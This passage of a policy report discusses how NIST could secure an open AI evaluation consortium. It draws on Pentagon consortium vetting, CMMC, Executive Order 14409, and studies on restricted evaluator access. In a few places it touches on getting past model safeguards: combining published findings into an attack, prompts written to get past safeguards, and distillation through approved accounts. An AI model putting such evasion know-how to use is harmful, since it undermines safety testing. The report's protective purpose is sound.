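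Checks on foreigners would not catch a corrupt insider. NBC News reports that a nuclear safety program manager went to prison for taking almost $500,000 in bribes. The Department of Energy has had an insider threat program since 2014, but GAO found that it had not implemented seven required measures, even after independent reviewers made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, according to HSToday.

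NIST could detect some leaks by putting a few distinctive, invented questions into each copy of a sequestered test set that it had to share, then checking whether new models recited them. Researchers used much the same idea to catch Baidu's ERNIE model reciting a programming test. If a model completed a question that only one member had received, NIST would know to investigate that member's copy first.

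## Defense research consortia

The Pentagon's prototype consortia are the closest large-scale parallel to an open AI evaluation consortium. Some have as many as 1,000 members, including large arms makers, start-ups and universities, and a small company can join for as little as $250 a year. The Pentagon uses further checks to keep its more sensitive information from most of them. Depending on the work it wants, a member may have to qualify to receive export-controlled data, disclose its foreign owners, secure its computers and obtain clearances.

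### How the consortia work

The Pentagon funds this work through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of the rules for ordinary government contracts. The two sides can negotiate intellectual property and other terms from scratch, which helps attract companies that seldom sell to the government. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) counted 28 consortia that received such awards in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. The awards totaled about $24.3 billion, including about $7.6 billion for the COVID-19 response.

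Most of the consortia have a private manager, usually a nonprofit, that recruits members, collects their dues and sends them the Pentagon's requests for proposals, which outsiders usually can't see. The Pentagon picks a winner and pays the manager, which then signs a separate agreement with the winning company. The manager also earns a fee. *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021), by the Pentagon's inspector general, examined 13 agreements and found fees ranging from about 1.5% to 6% of a project's cost. One manager could earn $155 million from a single agreement.

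NIST signs a contract with every member of its AI consortium, but the Pentagon is not a party to the agreement among a defense consortium's members. It therefore depends on the consortium's manager to enforce the rules.

Consortia bring in more bidders. Space Force staff told GAO that they received 20 proposals for one requirement, when they usually received seven. But some parts of the Pentagon manage without a consortium. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for breakthrough research, said the agency was well enough known to attract nontraditional companies on its own and did not want to pay a consortium manager.

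More than 99% of the consortium money went to prototypes, and members compete for those projects. A company that wants to build a better camera has to read the Army's request but does not normally need access to a rival's camera. The Navy's shipbuilding research consortium is more like NIST's because it brings together 11 major shipyards and shares its research results across the industry. However, it received only $34.6 million over the three years.

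### Membership and export-controlled data

The National Security Technology Accelerator (NSTXL) manages two of these agreements and offers one membership for both. S²MARTS covers electronics and related military technology, and the Space Enterprise Consortium (SpEC) covers space. NSTXL's *Why Become a Member?* lists annual dues of $250 for companies with revenue below $10 million, $2,500 for universities, and $10,000 for the largest companies.

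Foreign companies can apply if they are from a NATO country and have the identification code required to register as government contractors, according to NSTXL. NIST's consortium has no such list of eligible countries. Membership alone is enough to access the S²MARTS requests. To access the space consortium's requests, members also need an approved DD Form 2345, according to NSTXL's *Is a DD2345 form required to access SpEC opportunities?* The form certifies that a company may receive militarily important technical data that the government does not release to the public.

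A Norwegian company could therefore join NSTXL and read S²MARTS requests, unless a particular request had its own restrictions. It could not read the space requests because it would not qualify for the form, which is for American and Canadian contractors. NSTXL can admit the company without running a second consortium.

Tallgrass, the fictional Ohio company with a Korean parent, would get further. Its parent could not join NSTXL because South Korea is not in NATO, but Tallgrass probably could because it is an American company. If it also obtained the form, it could read the space consortium's requests. Nationality rules like these stop a foreign company more reliably than they stop its American subsidiary, so the Pentagon reviews ownership separately.

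### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews foreign ownership, control or influence at companies that do classified work, assessing whether a foreign interest could direct a company or obtain sensitive information through it. In May 2026, the Pentagon proposed extending this review to many unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million.

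Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328. Arnold & Porter's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence Disclosure Requirements to Unclassified Contracts* (2026) describes some of the questions:

- Does a foreign person own 5% or more of any class of the company's shares, directly or indirectly?
- Does a foreign person sit on the board or hold a management job?
- Does the company have any contract or other arrangement with a foreign person?
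- Did any one foreign person provide 5% or more of its revenue or income last year?

The Pentagon's form is much more precise than the ownership certificate in NIST's food-testing agreement. If a foreign firm held a quarter of a company's shares and a seat on its board, the company would have to report that firm twice on the Pentagon's form but might not have to report it at all on NIST's. Under the proposed rule, companies would also have to name their ultimate owners and keep their answers up to date throughout the contract.

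A foreign owner would not automatically rule a company out. If the Pentagon found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a plan and put it into effect within 90 days. A company with an unresolved risk could not receive or renew a covered contract.

The questions are so broad that they will produce many false alarms. A university with one overseas research partner would answer yes to the third, and so would a toolmaker that exports to Canada. The proposed rule also counts anyone who is not a US citizen or national as a foreign interest, including a start-up founder with a green card. A "yes" only starts a closer review, but DCSA staff have to conduct it.

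The Pentagon estimates the rule could affect up to 37,740 organizations within a year, about 57% of them small businesses, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner*. Early commenters said DCSA's reviews already often took 40 weeks or more, and argued that the rule was incompatible with other transaction agreements, which depend on bringing in nontraditional companies quickly. PSC, a trade group for government contractors, supports risk-based checks but warned of delays and barriers for subcontractors.

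Commercial products are normally exempt from the review, so a developer that sold the Pentagon its ordinary AI service might avoid it unless a senior official decided that the contract put sensitive data or systems at risk.

### The 110 security requirements

Hackers can still steal files from a company with no foreign ties. NIST's SP 800-171, which RAND recommends as part of its security level 3, sets 110 requirements for computers that hold controlled unclassified information. These include rules on access rights, encryption, activity logs and responding to break-ins. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle such information to follow the standard.

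For years, defense contractors largely attested to their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, the inspector general found that companies were not consistently meeting those requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. The full rollout was due to take three years.

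| Level | Information | Requirements | Original check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Yearly self-assessment | Still in force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or an outside assessor if the information is defense-related | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Controlled information for critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors every three years | Suspended |

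Outside assessments were to become a regular condition of contracts in November 2026. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, suspended them on July 13 in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Byte Back (2026) reports that officials also told contracting staff to remove the level 3 requirement and the outside assessments from existing contracts at the next opportunity.

The main problem was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment and there were about 100 accredited assessors. Each company needed an assessment every three years, so each assessor would have had to complete more than 300 a year. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. Officials had told GAO they could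 issue waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the assessments.

Cost was the other complaint. The Pentagon had estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration put the cost of outside certification at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure is more than 2,000 times what the same firm might pay to join NSTXL. The two agencies' estimates may not cover the same work, because a company that has never met the requirements has to spend money on its computers before an assessment.

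Checking the assessors also proved difficult. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes a 2025 audit that found the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its own procedures for verifying assessors' eligibility. DoD OIG recommended checking employment records to confirm that certified staff worked for the assessors that listed them. It also wanted the Pentagon to revoke the authorization of any assessor whose quality-control leads could not show they were certified.

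The Pentagon asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors also complained that officials marked controlled information inconsistently. If an official marks a harmless document as controlled, every company that receives it has to protect it with all 110 measures, and staff who see too many such documents may stop taking the marking seriously.

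Universities had similar concerns. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and more help from Pentagon experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Rules written for an arms factory can be awkward to apply at a university where one laboratory handles defense data and thousands of students bring their own laptops.

The 110 requirements and the duty to report cyber incidents remain in force. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some checks by its own staff. By late October 2026, its reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

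### Clearances for classified work

A company needs a facility clearance for classified work. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for one (SOFWERX, 2024). DCSA then looks at the company's structure and foreign ties and checks whether its key managers qualify for personal clearances. The employees who do the classified work also need clearances, and their work must require the information.

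Even foreign-owned companies can qualify. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes a special security agreement for companies that foreigners effectively own or control. Cleared American directors and senior managers must take an active part in security, and the company must adopt strict security and export-control procedures. Before the company gets access to the most sensitive categories of information, such as top secret, the government may have to determine that the access would not harm national security.

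Even with an Ohio address, Tallgrass would have to put American directors in charge of security and limit what its parent company in Seoul could access before it could take on classified work.

| Check | What it examines | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Dues, and nationality in NSTXL's case | Ordinary requests for proposals |
| DD Form 2345 | Whether the company may receive restricted technical data | Export-controlled requests, such as those for SpEC |
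| Foreign-ownership review | Owners, directors, income and foreign agreements | Classified contracts now, and many unclassified ones if the proposed rule takes effect |
| SP 800-171 | Computer security | Work with controlled unclassified information |
| Clearances | The company, its managers and individual employees | Classified information that the work requires |

The checks overlap, and not every project needs all of them. Security terms can also vary between consortia because the Pentagon negotiates other transaction agreements individually.

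### What auditors found

The inspector general's 2021 audit is the best public evidence of how well these checks work in consortia. The auditors chose 13 agreements, worth a combined $24.6 billion and involving five managers. They did not draw a statistical sample, so their findings can show that a problem existed but not how common it was across all consortia.

Only one of the five managers vetted members for security before they joined, by asking for DD Form 2345 with the application. The other four checked only when a member wanted restricted information, if they checked at all. Pentagon staff relied on the managers and did not monitor who received the information.

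In one case, the Air Force told members they needed an approved form to receive the restricted attachments to a request. The manager had to verify the form, and the Air Force saw a copy only when a company submitted a proposal. The Air Force would therefore never have seen the form of a company that read the attachments and decided not to bid.

Another office sent consortium members a plan of all its possible projects for the year. The office had restricted the plan to government agencies and their contractors, but the auditors could not tell whether members counted as contractors, because most had no contract with the government.

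The Army also awarded a project to a company in New Zealand under an agreement that limited projects to American contractors. Foreign nationals needed approval from the Army's agreements officer and its security office, but neither had approved the company. The company also lacked a current profile in the government's contractor database, which staff use to check whether companies are barred from receiving awards. New Zealand is a close US ally, and nothing in the audit suggests that the company did anything wrong, but staff were able to bypass a written restriction without anyone stopping them.

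The auditors were also concerned that harmless details can become sensitive when combined. One manager posted Navy requests, including technology gaps and funding, on its public website. Navy staff had reviewed each request and decided that it did not need limited distribution. Together, the requests gave a clear picture of the government's interests in the electromagnetic spectrum, trusted microelectronics and hardware for strategic missions.

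The Army sent every member of its aviation and missile consortium a document listing each technology gap, requirement and budget for the year. As the consortium grew, Army staff began to worry about what the whole list revealed, and a security board started reviewing it before release. The inspector general recommended similar reviews across the Pentagon.

A spy could have used these weaknesses, though none is known to have led to a theft. A spy who joined a consortium, paid the dues and read the requests might leave no trace that an auditor would recognize.

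The Pentagon agreed with 12 of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with the other. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists four as still open, including recommendations to vet members when they join and to review the combined information they receive.

The inspector general found that officials often could not see which company had received a consortium award. The Pentagon began tracking the companies in June 2022, but GAO still had to combine several sources, including industry data, to work out how much each consortium had received. An agency that does not know who is working on a project will struggle to find every copy of its data after a breach.

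### Defense-funded papers with Chinese partners

In September 2025, the House Select Committee on China reported on university research rather than consortia. It identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had Pentagon support and Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions linked to China's defense research and industry. The committee released a similar report on the Energy Department three months later.

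Most of these papers would not have broken any of the rules described above. Basic research is usually meant for publication, so a physicist with a Pentagon grant may need neither DD Form 2345 nor a clearance. The committee mainly objected that the government had funded such partnerships at all, including some with institutions on its own blacklists. Tighter computer security or a better ownership form would have prevented few of these partnerships.

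Counting co-authors produces false alarms here too, because a large Chinese university can have both defense laboratories and departments that never work with them. The list is a reasonable place to start a review, but someone who understands the research still needs to assess each case.

### What NIST could borrow

NSTXL's two-tier membership would be the easiest part for NIST to copy. NIST could let almost anyone help with document templates and require more from members who want to see a closed model or the results of a dangerous test. Most of the roughly 190 members of its consortium would not notice the change. NIST has already planned separate groups for national-security work, so it would only be adding a level between those groups and general membership.

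NIST could also ask the questions on the Pentagon's ownership form, at least for that level. Although a 5% threshold would be excessive for someone who wants to comment on a dataset template, the answers would help NIST decide what protections to ask for when a member wants to test a closed model. For instance, NIST could require Tallgrass to keep consortium files off its parent's email system, a much lighter version of a DCSA agreement.

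Reviewing combined information is even more relevant to AI testing. One draft might report that a model's safeguards are weaker in Portuguese, a second that they fail in long conversations, and a third that the model is good at chemistry. Each finding could be fairly harmless alone, but a member who received all three would know how to start an attack. Before NIST sends members a new draft, someone should check what they could learn by combining it with earlier ones.

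SP 800-171 would supply the technical standard that the consortium's 2023 provisions lack. It requires blocking network traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. This rule might have prevented the accidents at Irregular if someone had also checked the setting.

Requiring all 110 measures of every member would be unrealistic. A defense contractor might spend heavily on security because it hopes to win a project, such as the Air Force's $14.5 million award for flight-training equipment. NIST cannot pay members under a CRADA, so a small nonprofit would have little reason to spend even a tenth of the Small Business Administration's estimate. If only ten members held sensitive material, NIST could inspect them itself and avoid the shortage of assessors that stopped CMMC.

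### Where a model differs from a document

The defense rules are mostly written for recipients who need a copy of the controlled information. A company cannot design a radar without reading its requirements, so the Pentagon checks the company and its computers before sending the file. An AI evaluator, however, can often test a model without receiving the weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own machines, it does not need to check whether a member's server meets SP 800-171, though the member still has to protect its test questions and the model's answers.

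Even with these controls, sharing a model can reveal more than sharing a document. A missile specification contains the same information however often an engineer reads it, but a model produces new output with each question. A member with a perfect security score could still use its approved account for distillation, so the developer would also have to monitor the number and kind of questions members ask.

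The Pentagon's labels would not automatically cover a contributed model either. Controlled unclassified information includes only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or holds for it. A company's own files do not qualify while they stay in the company's systems. If one member sent its weights directly to another, the 110 requirements might not apply unless NIST wrote them into the project's agreement. NIST plans to treat the models that companies submit to its AI Technology Evaluation as controlled information, but in that program NIST holds the models.

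Labels are also harder to use on a model's answers than on a report. An official can stamp a report with a notice that limits who may read it, but a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon. Most would be harmless and a few might be dangerous, and nobody will have read them all before the evaluator saves the file. The evaluator would have to treat the whole collection as sensitive until someone had sorted it.

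## What is lost when membership or results are restricted

Keeping people out of a test, or keeping its results secret, has drawbacks as well as benefits. The drawbacks are hard to see because nobody hears about the flaws that an excluded researcher would have noticed. In a recent example of such secrecy, the US government reportedly stopped its testing center's public reports in June 2026. In August it completed a framework for testing frontier models but has refused to publish it.

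### The case for restriction

People who favor restriction worry that a good evaluation could help an adversary. A hostile state could learn from it which model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and therefore worth stealing. If the evaluation also described how testers got past the model's safeguards, the state could use that description to get around them after stealing the model.

Each new member also adds a way for secrets to leak, and a single leak can defeat every other member's precautions, as happened with Meta's LLaMA weights. Tests of nuclear risk depend on classified knowledge, so testers need clearances that few researchers at a foreign university could get.

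Even some critics of the secrecy accept part of this. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator asks for more publication, but his letter also warns that adversaries could steal American technology and supports a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking for the government.

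### The case for openness

Advocates of openness expect a larger and more varied group to notice more problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside reviewers bring different skills and methods, which can expose a developer's blind spots. A small team of cleared malware specialists may know very little about how a model behaves in Italian. The defense consortia offer some support for openness because they brought in more bidders, though more bids do not guarantee a better result.

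Publication also lets others check the work and learn from it. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to discover its own faulty tests, which it might otherwise have kept running.

Other countries are also more likely to accept a test they can read. A regulator in Rome can hardly adopt an American standard without knowing what it measures. NIST is open about its rules, which is probably one reason buyers abroad take its face recognition scores seriously.

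Openness could also reduce reliance on evaluators that companies choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that carmakers and drug companies cannot simply vouch for their own products, and argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select. This overstates the problem, because government bodies in Britain and the United States also test models. But those tests depend on developers' cooperation, and the American results are now mostly secret, so a customer may see little besides what the developer or its chosen evaluator publishes.

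### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create two things.

A classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

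The other is a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to covered models. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", organizations that can use it early to protect things such as power grids and banks. The government helps choose these partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, so a developer could still release a model without taking part.

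The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role, even though NIST houses the center that had been testing these models for two years.

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials acted amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did.

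White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which did not explain why the reports had to stop.

In a June 30 letter, Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the center publish again where possible. As an example of what the pause could block, he cited the center's published findings of serious security flaws in DeepSeek's open models, which helped American businesses decide whether to use the models. Such a warning reveals nothing about an unreleased American model. It could help someone attack companies that already use DeepSeek, but those companies also need to know about the flaws.

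The pause was still in place in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has not blocked everything connected with the center, since Scale AI published its DualChem results in October.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

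The next day, staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing in Washington, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that uninvited companies did not know what the document contained. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union and the White House declined to comment.

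Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, soon objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" and couldn't see which companies had helped shape the framework.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". NIST has long kept the images in its face recognition tests secret while making the rules public. An adversary would gain little from knowing how many days the government keeps a model or how a developer can appeal a decision.

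A coalition of 28 groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, made a similar request in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

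Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the document on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was deciding, without any oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could use them. That argument goes further than the text of the order, which does not give the government a formal veto. But a company that remembered the license demand Anthropic faced in June might not feel entirely free to refuse.

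The suit has produced very little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages that the White House science office released in September with nearly everything blacked out. On October 30, the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that the government had to provide:

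| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

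The government has a fairly good argument for withholding the 28 messages. It says they draw on confidential customer lists, and a list of everyone with early access to a powerful model would also show a thief where to look. The first message dates from June 25, so the government was apparently approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework itself are harder to judge. The national-security exemption covers properly classified information, but in August an official defended the secrecy by arguing that even unclassified documents need not be public. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

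Publication alone would not solve another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Several other officials must be consulted, but all work for the government, and none has the job of checking the tests from outside.

### The center's ties to the White House

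In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please AI companies. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

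The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

The report contains no evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders can look for signs of interference when a center publishes its methods and scores. If it publishes nothing, they can't tell an honest center from one that gives in to pressure, which hurts the honest center too.

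The center's position was already unstable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward his former employer, Anthropic. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a description of the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

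### How limited access weakens an evaluation

Restrictions can also make an evaluation less accurate, even if everyone involved is honest. Two studies from January 2026 examined how.

Charnock and colleagues talked to experts and surveyed research papers, existing standards, and evaluation reports from companies and testers. They distinguish three things a developer can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with too little of any of these is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. One who lacks the time to repeat a test may also report a danger that isn't there.

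Evaluators often have very little time to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private safety laboratory, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days, and some get no access until the model is public. Their findings then come too late to affect the release, and the product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

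Query limits make distillation harder, but they also make rare dangers harder to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can make 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, partly to clarify a European Union code of practice that requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

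| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe developers can probably manage the security risks with measures such as temporary accounts, records of who opened what, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. They base this judgment on other industries, not on tests of those measures with AI models. They also acknowledge that running the measures takes staff time, which developers may not have.

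*Frontier AI Auditing*, a broader study with 48 authors, reviews how outsiders assess AI companies today and compares this with practice in fields such as financial auditing. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the highest level reached today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. The study recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

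The study also partly defends secrecy. Many details of a frontier model are legitimately confidential and mean little to non-experts, so publishing everything would not create well-founded trust. The study favors having auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

The two studies are not independent of each other, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both. Several of the second study's authors also work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit if more companies had to be audited. Neither study measured how many dangers a restricted evaluator misses. An experiment could measure this by planting known faults in a model and giving several teams different levels of access. Nobody has measured the effects of secrecy either, since there is no count of the attacks that the June pause prevented or the repairs it delayed.

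### Proposals for a middle course

Several proposals would keep the most sensitive material within a small group while letting more people help. For an open consortium, a good test is whether a foreign university, such as the University of Genoa, a current member, could contribute without seeing a sensitive model or an unfixed weakness.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accrediting evaluators at different grades and in different specialties. A separate body, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

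The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's standards for frontier models. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could tell whether it qualified.

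The Federation of American Scientists separately proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers could no longer choose a lenient one. But the fees would be optional, and the developers with the most to hide might not pay.

Graded membership would follow NSTXL's two levels. Any member could help design tests, but only a smaller, better-secured group would run them on closed models.

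All of these would need the verification and enforcement that RAND's comparison of security regimes found important, because an accredited laboratory that nobody inspects could be as careless as any other.

NIST can also delay publication or publish only a summary. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A weakness in an AI model may take much longer to fix, so NIST would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and publishing something an attacker could still use. Publishing a summary at the deadline would be a reasonable compromise. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators asked the administration for a similar format, an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary.

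| Proposal | Could Genoa contribute without seeing sensitive material? |
|---|---|
| Accredited evaluators | Yes, by writing tests for an accredited evaluator to run. If it became one itself, it would see the model. |
| Federally funded research centers | Only if the centers accepted ideas from outside, which the proposal does not depend on |
| Clearinghouse | Yes, if it assigned Genoa only open-weight models and other low-risk work |
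| Graded membership | Yes, if only the higher level received draft results |
| RAND's compliance measures | Not by themselves, but they would help keep the other arrangements honest |
| Delayed or summarized publication | Yes, by checking methods and published findings, though too late to catch an early mistake |

Graded membership fits the consortium best, but NIST would have to stop sending draft results to every member. Members could also still learn about weaknesses in models they can't access. Suppose Genoa writes 200 Italian prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and NIST runs them on a closed model. If NIST reports that 180 worked, Genoa has learned about an unfixed weakness, because it already has the prompts.

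NIST could withhold the score until the developer had fixed the problem, telling Genoa only whether its prompts had run correctly. That would protect the model, but a doctoral student who needed the score for a thesis might have to wait a year, and might choose to study an open-weight model instead.
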